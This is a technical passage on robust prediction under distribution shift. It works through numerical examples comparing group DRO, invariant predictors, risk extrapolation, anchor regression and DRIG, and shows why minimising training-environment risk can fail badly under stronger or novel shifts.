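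Kühne and colleagues give a numerical example on the same graph as the measuring device. The outcome $Y$ takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with equal probability. When $M = 0$, the reading $W$ is a coin flip unrelated to $Y$. When $M = 1$, $W$ is 1 if $Y \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The predictor that uses $W$ therefore predicts 0 when $M = 0$. When $M = 1$, it predicts $-1$ if $W = 0$ and $1/2$, the midpoint of the two remaining values, if $W = 1$.

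Liu and colleagues also prove that its worst-case risk occurs in an environment where each mutable covariate is a fixed function of its parents. Here $M$ has the single parent $Y$, so only eight functions are possible, and one can find the worst by comparing their squared errors.

| Outcome $Y$ | Squared error if $M=0$ | Squared error if $M=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $0$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| $1$ | 1 | 1/4 |

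The worst function sets $M = 1$ when $Y = 0$ and $M = 0$ otherwise, which gives a risk of $(1 + \tfrac14 + 1)/3 = 3/4$. Always predicting 0 has a risk of $2/3$ in every environment, so using the stable reading makes the worst case worse. The predictor is based on the assumption that the mode is uninformative about $Y$, but in this environment the device is in the informative mode only when $Y = 0$, and the predictor then gives $1/2$.

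On the same graph, using $W$ lowers the worst-case risk from 0.25 to 0.09 for one set of mechanisms and raises it from 0.67 to 0.75 for another. Training risk is not a reliable guide to which predictor is better. In the training environment of the second example, the predictor with $W$ has a risk of $1/4$ and the constant has a risk of $2/3$, so an analyst who chose by training risk would choose the predictor with the higher worst-case risk. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the worst-case risk of each subset directly, with a neural network that searches for the most harmful function. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of stable covariates, so they group subsets that must have the same worst-case risk and search only over the groups. In their analysis, this reduces the computation to a polynomial amount.

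The choice is simpler for ordinary invariant sets if the graph has no hidden variables and the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies. Every invariant set then excludes the forbidden variables, so none has a lower risk than the stable blanket in any environment.

Hidden common causes can remove this clear winner. In another example from Kühne and colleagues, the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, and there are three covariates:

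$$U_1 := aY + N_1, \qquad U_2 := \delta_e + N_2, \qquad U_3 := U_2 + N_3.$$

The shift $\delta_e$ depends on the environment. All noises have variance 1, but hidden causes give $N_1$ and $N_2$ a covariance of $1/2$, and do the same for $N_3$ and the noise of $Y$. Both $\{U_1\}$ and $\{U_2, U_3\}$ are invariant, but the set of all three covariates is not. Predicting from $\{U_1\}$ gives a risk of $1/(1+a^2)$. Predicting from $\{U_2, U_3\}$ gives $3/4$, because the difference $U_3 - U_2$ recovers $N_3$, which is correlated with $Y$. Which set is better therefore depends on $a$, even though the graph stays the same: $\{U_1\}$ is better for $a = 2$, where its risk is 0.2, and $\{U_2, U_3\}$ is better for $a = 1/2$, where the risk of $\{U_1\}$ is 0.8.

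An analyst who knows the whole model can predict with a linear function of $U_1$ and the difference $U_3 - U_2$. The difference cancels the shift, so the risk is $3/(3a^2+4)$ in every environment. This is 0.19 for $a = 2$ and 0.63 for $a = 1/2$, lower in both cases than the risk of either invariant set.

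## Why can the best predictor on the training environments fail arbitrarily badly elsewhere?

When some environments are missing from the data, the obvious substitute for the minimax problem is to minimise the worst-case risk over the training environments. Without further assumptions, the resulting predictor's guarantee covers only mixtures of those environments.

### Why the guarantee covers only mixtures

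Suppose that each record in a new population comes from training environment $e$ with probability $q_e$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in this population is

$$R_q(f) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} q_e R_e(f) \;\le\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(f).$$

The equality holds because risk is linear in the distribution, so the average loss in a mixed population is the weighted average of the losses in its parts. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst environment has all the weight. Minimising the worst-case risk over the training environments is therefore the same as minimising the worst-case risk over all mixtures of them.

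The standard method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large neural networks. One task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, with four groups defined by bird type and background (water or land). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that relies on the background can have a low average loss. With a strong penalty on large network weights, group DRO correctly classified 84.6% of the test images in its worst group. Ordinary training correctly classified 21.3% in its worst group with the same penalty and 60.0% with standard settings.

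Mixtures are the right set when only the proportions of known groups can change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, where patients are grouped by the combination of tests their doctors ordered, and the frequency of each combination changes with clinical practice. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other uses of group DRO, such as choosing the proportions of data sources for pre-training. But no mixture of the four groups in the bird task includes a photograph of a waterbird in snow.

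Changing the measure of risk does not extend the guarantee. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove the same equivalence for regret, which is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk achievable in the same environment. They can also cover environments whose conditional mean of $Y$ is a weighted average of the training ones if the distribution of the covariates never changes, but this is still interpolation between environments. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also allows shifts within each group, which goes beyond mixtures but requires the analyst to decide how large those shifts can be.

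### A shift stronger than any in training

In the three-variable model, let the training environments have $s^2 = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$. A mixture that gives weight $q$ to the second environment has the risk

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+q),$$

which is also the risk in a single environment with shift variance $q$. For these predictors, the mixtures therefore cover shift variances from 0 to 1 and nothing beyond.

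Every weight $b$ has its highest training risk at $s^2=1$, so group DRO gives the same answer as ordinary regression in that environment. The solution is $b = 1/3$, with a worst-case training risk of $2/3$. More generally, *MixMax* (2024) states that if one can find the best predictor for any mixture of environments, then the best predictor for the hardest mixture solves group DRO. The hardest mixture is the one with the highest risk under its own best predictor, and here it consists entirely of the $s^2=1$ environment.

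Outside the training range, the risk of this predictor is

$$R_s(1/3) = \frac{4}{9} + \frac{1+s^2}{9} = \frac{5+s^2}{9}.$$

At $s^2 = 100$, this predictor's risk is $105/9$, or about 11.7, while a predictor chosen for shifts up to that strength has a worst-case risk of 0.99. The coverage gap is $(s^2-1)/9$, which is 11 at $s^2=100$ and grows without limit as stronger shifts become possible. Minimising the largest regret instead gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.41, which raises the risk at $s^2=100$ to 17.2.

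The risk at $s^2=100$ equals a combination of the two training risks with weights 100 and $-99$, but no real population contains a negative share of an environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) nevertheless proposes minimising the worst case over combinations with limited negative weights, which assumes that future shifts are larger versions of those seen in training.

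Christiansen and colleagues consider a predictor that is minimax over a set of interventions $\mathcal{I}_1$, when the interventions that actually occur form a set $\mathcal{I}_2$. The predictor's worst-case risk over $\mathcal{I}_2$ is no higher than the causal predictor's if $\mathcal{I}_2$ lies inside $\mathcal{I}_1$, but it can be higher if $\mathcal{I}_2$ contains anything outside $\mathcal{I}_1$. Their proof uses one covariate that shares a hidden cause with the outcome and is shifted by a constant $c$ between 0 and $K$. The minimax slope differs from the causal slope by a nonzero amount $d$, which adds a term $d^2c^2$ to the risk. This term grows without limit as the shifts increase beyond $K$, while the causal predictor's risk stays the same.

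How large a shift a predictor can withstand depends on the largest shift in its training environments. If the largest shift variance in training is $t^2$, group DRO chooses $b = 1/(2+t^2)$. Setting $R_s(b)$ equal to 1, the causal predictor's risk, and solving for $s^2$ shows that the causal predictor has the lower risk when $s^2$ exceeds $2t^2+2$.

| Largest training shift $t^2$ | Weight $b$ | Training worst-case risk | Risk at $s^2=100$ | Causal predictor is better above |
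|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.5 | $s^2 = 2$ |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 11.7 | $s^2 = 4$ |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.68 | $s^2 = 8$ |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.54 | $s^2 = 22$ |

The predictor thus still beats the causal one under shifts with somewhat more than twice the largest training variance. This agrees with Christiansen and colleagues, who recommend departing from the causal predictor only if there is reason to believe that the true set is not much larger than the assumed one. The training data do not provide that reason, so the analyst has to know something about what could happen to $X_2$ in the future.

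### A shift in a mechanism that never changed

Now let the training environments differ only in $X_1$. Its variance might be 1 in one environment and 10 in another, while $X_2 := Y + N_2$ in both. The prediction error of $f_b$ does not involve $X_1$, so the best weight is $b=1/2$, as in the undisturbed model, with a risk of $1/2$ in every training environment. At $s^2=100$ its risk is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 \cdot 101 = 25.5.$$

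This predictor passes every check for invariance on the training data, because every training environment has the same conditional distribution of $Y$ given both covariates, and the same best regression weights, residual distribution and risk. The causal predictor is invariant too, but its training risk is twice as high, so invariant risk minimization would also select $b=1/2$.

More environments of this type do not help, even in unlimited number, because they all share the same conditional distribution of $Y$ and $X_2$ given $X_1$. Any weighted average of them also has this conditional distribution, even if some weights are negative. Extrapolating the training risks is therefore useless here, since each risk is $1/2$ and so is any such average. The same limitation applies to a more favourable theoretical result. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*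 (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines extrapolation in terms of reweighting the training groups, and proves that ordinary risk minimisation, or a noisy version of it, is minimax-optimal for that task. This definition does not cover a shift of $X_2$ if no training environment contains one.

It may seem that the analyst should simply have distrusted $X_2$, but there is another causal model in which distrusting $X_2$ is the mistake. Let the noises be Gaussian, and consider

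$$X_2 := X_1 + M, \qquad Y := \tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 + N',$$

where $M$ has variance 2, $N'$ has variance $1/2$, and both are independent of $X_1$ and of each other. Here $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$ instead of an effect. One can check that this model fits the data by setting $M = N_Y + N_2$ and $N' = \tfrac12(N_Y - N_2)$, which turns it into the original model. These two combinations are uncorrelated and therefore, being jointly Gaussian, independent. The two models agree on the joint distribution of all three variables under every intervention on $X_1$, but they disagree about what happens when something shifts $X_2$. In the original model $Y$ does not react. In the rival model $Y$ moves by half the shift.

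| Predictor | Training risk, both models | Risk at $s^2=100$ if $X_2$ is an effect | Risk at $s^2=100$ if $X_2$ is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ | 0.5 | 25.5 | 0.5 |

Each predictor is reliable in one model and fails badly in the other. A compromise with $b=1/4$ has a risk of 6.9 in both, but that risk also grows with $s^2$. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) similarly finds that, in a broader class of linear models, the worst-case risk of every predictor considered increases linearly with the strength of the unseen shift.

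### Too few environments, or too many models

The failures at $s^2=100$ have two causes, which call for different remedies. The first is that the analyst minimised the worst case over too small a set. Even someone who knows the causal model perfectly can make this mistake, by believing that shifts of $X_2$ never have variance above 1. The remedy is to repeat the calculation with a larger set.

The other cause is that several causal models fit the training data but predict different effects for interventions that have not yet occurred. Enlarging the set does not help here, because the analyst does not know which distributions to add. In the example with training shifts only in $X_1$, an analyst may know that shifts of $X_2$ up to variance 100 are coming and still not know whether to use $X_1$ alone or the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the training shifts are instead on $X_2$ itself, with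 $s^2=0$ and $s^2=1$, the analyst can rule out the rival model, because it would require the variance of $Y$ to rise from 2 to 2.25 between the two environments.

Christiansen and colleagues' definition of distribution generalization makes this ambiguity precise. Write $R^M(f)$ for the worst-case risk of $f$ over a given set of interventions when $M$ is the true model. The training distribution and the class of models admit generalization to these interventions if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is one function $f_\varepsilon$ such that

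$$R^{M}(f_\varepsilon) - \inf_{g} R^{M}(g) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for every model $M$ in the class that has the observed training distribution. The analyst must therefore choose $f_\varepsilon$ before learning which of the models is true.

The definition concerns excess worst-case risk, so a problem can satisfy it even if every predictor has a high risk. It also ignores sampling error, because it treats the training distribution as known exactly. With several training environments, the definition extends naturally to the models that fit all of them. For the two models in the table, the condition fails for any small $\varepsilon$, because a nearly optimal weight on $X_2$ must be close to $1/102$ if $X_2$ is an effect and close to $1/2$ if it is a cause.

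Christiansen and colleagues show that generalization is guaranteed if all the models that fit the training data imply the same interventional distributions. A weaker condition is also enough. If these models share the same causal predictor and one of the interventions is confounding-removing, the causal predictor is a minimax solution in every model, even if the models disagree about other details. The guarantee therefore depends on the class of models as well as the data. In this example, an analyst who knows that $X_2$ is measured after $Y$ can exclude the rival model, which removes the ambiguity, and can calculate $b=1/102$ without having seen any shift of $X_2$.

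*Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about choosing actions instead of predictions. If some environments are unobserved, one cannot solve the worst-case problem without further assumptions.

### A hidden scale that no training data reveal

One might hope that knowing the graph and the causal predictor always removes the ambiguity. Christiansen and colleagues disprove this with a small model that has an observed external variable $A$ and a hidden variable $H$:

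$$A := \varepsilon_A, \qquad H := \sigma\varepsilon_H, \qquad X := \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H, \qquad Y := \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H.$$

The four noise terms are independent and, for the numbers below, have variance 1. The scale $\sigma > 0$ determines how widely $H$ varies. But $H$ enters both $X$ and $Y$ only as $H/\sigma$, which equals $\varepsilon_H$ whatever $\sigma$ is. The distribution of $A$, $X$ and $Y$ is therefore the same for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 100$, so the two values can't be distinguished with any amount of training data. The causal slope $\beta$ can still be identified from the data if $\gamma \neq 0$, because $A$ then affects $X$ but is independent of $H$.

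The interventions replace the assignment of $X$ with $X := iH$, where $i$ is a positive number from a bounded set. This makes $X$ equal to $i\sigma\varepsilon_H$, so the hidden scale suddenly matters. A predictor with slope $b$ has the error

$$Y - bX = \big[(\beta-b)\,i\sigma + 1\big]\varepsilon_H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

and its risk is $\big[(\beta-b)\,i\sigma+1\big]^2 + 1$. For the causal slope, $b=\beta$, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the risk is 2 for every $\sigma$. For any other slope the risk goes to infinity as $\sigma$ grows.

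Take $\beta = 1$ and let $i=1$ be the only intervention. The best slope is then $1 + 1/\sigma$. With this slope, the $X$ term cancels $H$'s contribution to the outcome, so only $\varepsilon_Y$ remains and the risk is 1. An analyst who guesses that $\sigma=1$ would choose a slope of 2.

| Hidden scale $\sigma$ | Best slope | Lowest risk | Risk of causal slope 1 | Risk of slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
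| 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 82 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 2 | 9,802 |

All four rows have the same training distribution. For any slope other than $\beta$ and any number $c$, some value of $\sigma$ makes the excess worst-case risk at least $c$. The causal slope's risk is twice the lowest achievable in every row, so distribution generalization fails for every slope. But the causal slope's excess risk never exceeds 1 here, which is a good reason to prefer it when $\sigma$ is unknown.

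This construction depends on a peculiar intervention. During training, $X$ depends on $H$ only through $H/\sigma$, but the intervention makes $X$ depend on $H$ directly. Christiansen and colleagues rule out such cases by restricting how the hidden variables may enter the new assignment. Either the set of interventions must include one that removes confounding, or the hidden variables must enter every intervention only through the same term as in training. They call interventions of the second type confounding-preserving, and these include shifts such as the term $A$ in the three-variable model. Under either restriction, generalization is possible if the training distribution determines the causal predictor. If the interventions produce covariate values outside the training range, an additional assumption about extrapolation is needed.

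### When the loss has an upper limit

The risks above can grow without limit because squared error is unbounded. If the loss always lies between 0 and $L$, the coverage gap of a predictor $f$ is at most $L - R_{tr}(f)$, and its excess worst-case risk is at most $L - R^*$. Failing arbitrarily badly then means coming as close to these limits as the environments allow.

Suppose we cap the squared error at 4 in the three-variable model with Gaussian noise. The predictor with $b=1/2$ has a capped risk of 0.50 without shifts and 3.17 at $s^2=100$, and its risk approaches 4 as the shifts grow stronger. The causal predictor's risk stays at 0.92. The cap keeps the risk bounded, but the predictor with $b=1/2$ still fails, because nearly every prediction has the maximum loss under strong shifts.

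A classifier's loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its risk is its error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Coloured MNIST, an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows how close to that limit a classifier can get. They started from grey images of handwritten digits and gave each a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but reversed the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

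*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour, which makes the error rates easy to work out.

| Classifier | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Shape only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Combining the shape and colour bits does not lower the training error, because colour is more reliable than shape in both training environments and the best classifier therefore always follows colour. Group DRO with the error rate as its risk would choose colour too, since its worst-case training error is 20%, compared with 25% for shape. Over all reversal probabilities, shape is the minimax choice, because at a probability of 0.5 colour gives no information about the label and no classifier can have an error below 25%. The colour classifier's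 coverage gap is 70 percentage points in the test environment and would reach its maximum of 80 if the colours were always reversed.

Trained networks behaved much as this calculation predicts. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. In the test environment, a network given only grey images reached 73.0%, close to the theoretical 75%, and invariant risk minimization reached 66.9%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a similar conflict between training and test performance. Networks learned to ignore colour when differences between the training risks were penalized, but this could require a higher worst-case training risk than group DRO would have produced.

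Invariant risk minimization could improve on ordinary training here because the reversal probability differed between the two training environments, which showed that the link between colour and label was unstable. If the reversal probability had been 0.1 in both, colour would have passed every invariance test, just as $X_2$ does when the training shifts affect only $X_1$.

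## What can be guaranteed against stronger shifts in directions already observed?

A shift direction is a combination of variables that an intervention moves or spreads. Suppose future interventions may be stronger than any in training, but act only along shift directions in which the training data already vary. We can then estimate from the training data how a predictor's error responds to a small shift, and in a linear model we can scale that response up to a larger shift. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a method with an exact worst-case guarantee.

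### Splitting the error with an anchor

The method needs an anchor, an observed variable that influences the system but is not influenced by it. The anchor could be the location, time period or experimental batch a record comes from. The analyst needs it only for training.

In the three-variable model, suppose the analyst records the shift $A$ of $X_2$, and that $A$ has variance 1 in training. Regressing the error of $f_b$ on $A$ splits it into an explained part, $-bA$, and a remainder, $(1-b)N_Y - bN_2$. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the training risk. Anchor regression multiplies the mean square of the explained part by a number $\gamma \ge 0$ and minimises the sum:

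$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2, \qquad \text{with the minimum at } b = \frac{1}{2+\gamma}.$$

This objective is the risk $R_s(b)$ at $s^2=\gamma$. An analyst who chooses $\gamma = 100$ minimises the risk under shifts with a hundred times the training variance, although no such shift has occurred.

For a general linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$ and error $r = Y - \beta^\top X$, let $P_A r$ be the part of $r$ that a linear regression on the anchor explains. The objective is then

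$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

The anchor regression loss is as easy to minimise as ordinary least squares. One multiplies by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ the part of each variable that the anchor explains, then runs an ordinary regression on the altered data.

### Why the objective equals a worst-case risk

The proof relies on linearity. Collect the covariates, the outcome and any hidden variables in a vector $Z$, and let

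$$Z = BZ + \varepsilon + MA,$$

where $B$ contains the causal coefficients and $M$ describes how strongly each anchor shifts each variable. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $A$. Solving for $Z$ gives $Z = (I-B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + MA)$. The prediction error is a weighted sum of the entries of $Z$, so it has the form $w^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$ for some vector $w$ that depends on the predictor and on $B$. Its explained part is $w^\top MA$ and the remainder is $w^\top\varepsilon$.

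A new environment replaces $MA$ with some other shift $v$. If $v$ is constant, the risk becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2\big] + (w^\top v)^2.$$

The permitted shifts are now all vectors $v$ whose square along any direction is at most $\gamma$ times the mean squared training shift along that direction, so that $(u^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top MA)^2]$ for all vectors $u$. Taking $u = w$ shows that the risk is at most $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$, which is the anchor regression objective. For every linear predictor, one of the permitted shifts attains this bound, so the objective equals the worst-case risk, and minimising it solves the minimax problem among linear predictors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same for random shifts that are independent of the noise, with $\mathbb{E}[(u^\top v)^2]$ in place of $(u^\top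 v)^2$.

The permitted shifts form an ellipsoid. A larger $\gamma$ enlarges it without changing its shape, and its width is zero for every $\gamma$ in any direction with no training variation. In the three-variable model, the ellipsoid is the interval of constant shifts of $X_2$ between $-\sqrt\gamma$ and $\sqrt\gamma$. The version for random shifts covers every $s^2 \le \gamma$.

### From least squares to instrumental variables

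With $\gamma = 1$, the two parts of the error have equal weight, and anchor regression is ordinary least squares. Least squares therefore has a guarantee, but only for shifts about as large as those in training. With $\gamma = 0$, anchor regression first removes everything the anchor explains, then gives the best predictor for an environment without shifts.

As $\gamma$ grows without limit, anchor regression approaches instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects when hidden variables influence both the covariates and the outcome. A valid instrument is independent of those hidden variables and affects the outcome only through the covariates. Instrumental-variables regression minimises the explained part of the error and ignores the rest. In the three-variable model, this forces the coefficient of $X_2$ to be zero but leaves the coefficient of $X_1$ undetermined,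 because $A$ does not affect $X_1$. Of the remaining solutions, the limit of anchor regression is the one with the lowest training risk, which gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 1 and is therefore the causal predictor.

| $\gamma$ | Weight $b$ | Risk at $s^2=0$ | Risk at $s^2=1$ (training) | Risk at $s^2=100$ | Risk at $s^2=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25.5 | 250.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 11.7 | 111.7 |
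| 10 | 0.083 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 7.79 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the row for $\gamma=100$, the risk is 0.98 if no shift occurs, although 0.50 was attainable. The guarantee covers shifts up to $s^2=100$, where the risk is 0.99. If everything is Gaussian, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk over that range. At $s^2=1000$, ten times that limit, the risk rises only to 1.08, though the causal predictor has a lower risk once $s^2$ exceeds 202.

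The loss of accuracy can be larger than in this table if a hidden variable makes the causal predictor inaccurate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which $X$ is the sum of an anchor with values $\pm1$, a hidden variable $H$ and noise, while $Y$ is $X + 2H$ plus noise. The hidden variable and the noises have variance 1. Anchor regression with $\gamma=0$ has a slope of 2, least squares has a slope of about 1.67, and instrumental variables gives the causal slope of 1. If $X$ then shifts by 1.8, the risks of these three predictors are 6.24, 4.66 and 5.00, respectively. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has a slope of 1.29 and a risk of 4.29, lower than all three.

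### Why the causal coefficients need not be identified

The proof uses the causal coefficients $B$, but the analyst does not need to know them, because they enter the objective only through the two parts of the error, which can both be measured in the training data. Every linear predictor therefore has the same worst-case risk under any two causal models that imply the same joint distribution of the anchor, covariates and outcome.

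The earlier rival model, in which $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, shows this concretely if we let the anchor act on the outcome as well:

$$X_2 := X_1 + M' + A, \qquad Y := \tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2 + N' - \tfrac12A.$$

As before, $M'$ has variance 2, $N'$ has variance $1/2$, and all noises are Gaussian and independent. The anchor's direct effect on $Y$ cancels its effect through $X_2$, so $Y$ does not change with $A$, just as in the original model. All four observed variables have the same joint distribution in the two models, so no amount of data can reveal whether the causal coefficient of $X_2$ is 0 or $\tfrac12$. But strengthening $A$ has the same effect in both models, so $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$ is minimax in both.

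An economist who assumes that $A$ is a valid instrument rules out the rival model and concludes that the coefficient is 0. Anchor regression's guarantee doesn't need this assumption. It covers a stronger version of the anchor's full effect, including the direct effect on $Y$. It does not cover an intervention that shifts $X_2$ alone, which is a new direction in the rival model.

The limit of anchor regression can even be far from the causal predictor. Suppose the anchor acts only on the outcome, so that $Y := X_1 + N_Y + A$ and $X_2 := Y + N_2$. The error of $f_b$ is $(1-b)(N_Y + A) - bN_2$, and the best weight is

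$$b = \frac{1+\gamma}{2+\gamma},$$

which approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. For $\gamma=100$ and a shift variance of 100 the risk is 0.99, whereas the causal predictor has a risk of 101. The effect $X_2$ is now the reliable covariate, because it moves together with the outcome.

If one anchor shifts $Y$ and a second, independent anchor shifts $X_2$, no weight removes both shifts. The best weight is $\tfrac12$, and the worst-case risk is $(1+\gamma)/2$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ increases. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the condition that excludes this case projectability. It requires that there be a linear predictor for which the part of the error explained by the anchors is zero. An analyst can test this condition on the training data to find out whether protection against arbitrarily strong shifts is possible.

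### Choosing $\gamma$

The guarantee is exact only if the analyst chooses $\gamma$ correctly, and $\gamma$ measures shift strength as a multiple of the training variation. If $A$ had a variance of 0.01 in training, $\gamma=100$ would protect only against shifts up to $s^2=1$.

Suppose the true limit is $s^2 > \gamma$. In the three-variable model the risk then exceeds the guaranteed value by

$$(s^2-\gamma)\,b^2 = \frac{s^2-\gamma}{(2+\gamma)^2}.$$

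In general, the difference is the excess strength multiplied by the mean square of the explained part. If $\gamma$ is too low, the error therefore grows without limit as shifts get stronger, although slowly if $\gamma$ is already large. If $\gamma$ is too high, the added risk is bounded in this model, because the weight only moves closer to zero. If the true limit is 100, choosing $\gamma=1000$ raises the worst-case risk from 0.990 to 0.998, while choosing $\gamma=10$ raises it to 1.54. This asymmetry favours a high $\gamma$ when strong shifts are plausible. When they are not, a high $\gamma$ raises the risk unnecessarily. With a true limit of 1, for example, $\gamma=100$ gives a worst-case risk of 0.98 instead of 0.67.

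Testing on held-out records from the pooled training data does not help choose $\gamma$. Least squares has the lowest risk on that distribution by definition, so with enough data this test always selects $\gamma=1$. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, say that without data from the target environment the user must rely on knowledge of the subject, as when choosing the radius of a ball of distributions.

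For Gaussian data, $\gamma$ also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. Each value of the anchor has its own risk, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises a quantile of these risks. For the 95% quantile, $\gamma$ is 3.84, which is the 95% quantile of a squared standard normal variable. In the three-variable model this gives $b=0.17$, and the risk is at most 0.83 for 95% of anchor values. But this percentage weights anchor values by how often they occur in training, so it does not indicate how much stronger future shifts could be.

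Small environments also limit the protection that a large $\gamma$ can provide. If the anchor is the environment label, the explained part of the error is its mean in each environment. With $n$ records per environment, the squared sample mean overestimates the squared true mean by an average of the error variance divided by $n$. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that the effective $\gamma$ therefore cannot exceed $n$ when all environments have the same size. The same calculation gives an effective value of $\gamma n/(n+\gamma-1)$. With 20 records per environment, setting $\gamma=100$ gives an effective $\gamma$ of about 17.

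### Using changes in variance

If the analyst observes only a label for the environment, rather than $A$ itself as assumed so far, anchor regression can use differences in means but not differences in spread. Suppose there are two equally large training environments, with $s^2=0$ and $s^2=1$, and $A$ has mean zero in both. The error of $f_b$ then also has mean zero in both, so the term multiplied by $\gamma$ is zero, and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares weight, $b=0.4$, for every positive $\gamma$.

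Shen and colleagues use the difference in spread with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It compares each environment's risk with that of a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the noise has the smallest mean square in every direction. With environment weights $\omega_e$ that sum to 1, the objective is

$$R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

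With $\gamma=0$ the method is least squares in the reference environment, and with $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. For large $\gamma$ it drives the average gradient of the risk across environments towards the gradient in the reference environment, which gives the method its name.

In the example, $R_1(b) - R_0(b) = b^2$ and both weights are $\tfrac12$. The objective is therefore $(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+\gamma/2)$, which is the risk at $s^2 = \gamma/2$. With $\gamma=200$, the minimizer is $b=1/102$, the same predictor that anchor regression finds with $\gamma=100$ when $A$ is observed.

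Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk of any linear predictor over a specific set of environments. The set contains every environment where the mean squared noise in each direction is at most the reference value plus $\gamma$ times the average increase in training. This holds even if the causal coefficients aren't identified. If the environments differ from the reference only by constant shifts, DRIG is equivalent to anchor regression. Otherwise it can protect against shifts in more directions. With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions, but DRIG protects against shifts in all directions if the second environment adds noise to every variable.

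### Extrapolating the risks themselves

Risk extrapolation (REx), the extension of group DRO to limited negative weights, needs neither an anchor nor a reference environment. If no weight may be lower than $\lambda_{\min}$ and the weights sum to 1, the objective in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* for $m$ environments is

$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e(f).$$

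Let the training environments again have $s^2=0$ and $s^2=1$. Because the risk is affine in $s^2$ (a constant plus a multiple of $s^2$), weights of $1-k$ on the first environment and $k$ on the second give

$$(1-k)R_0(b) + kR_1(b) = R_0(b) + kb^2 = (1-b)^2 + b^2(1+k).$$

This equals the risk at $s^2=k$. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=-99$ allows $k=100$ and yields $b=1/102$ again. However, the weighted combination of the two distributions is not the distribution at $s^2=100$. If the noises are Gaussian, the combination assigns a negative density to $X_2=0$. The risks agree only because the squared error of a linear predictor is determined by means, variances and covariances.

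REx offers no benefit when the training risks do not differ, as in the earlier example with shifts only in $X_1$, where it gives $b=\tfrac12$ for any $\lambda_{\min}$.

The paper also proposes a second version, which was simpler and more stable in its experiments. It minimises the sum of the training risks plus $\beta$ times their variance. In the example the variance is $b^4/4$, which is tiny when $b$ is small, so $\beta$ has to be about four million to give $b=1/102$. $\beta$ has no direct interpretation as the strength of a shift, so it is harder to choose than $\gamma$.

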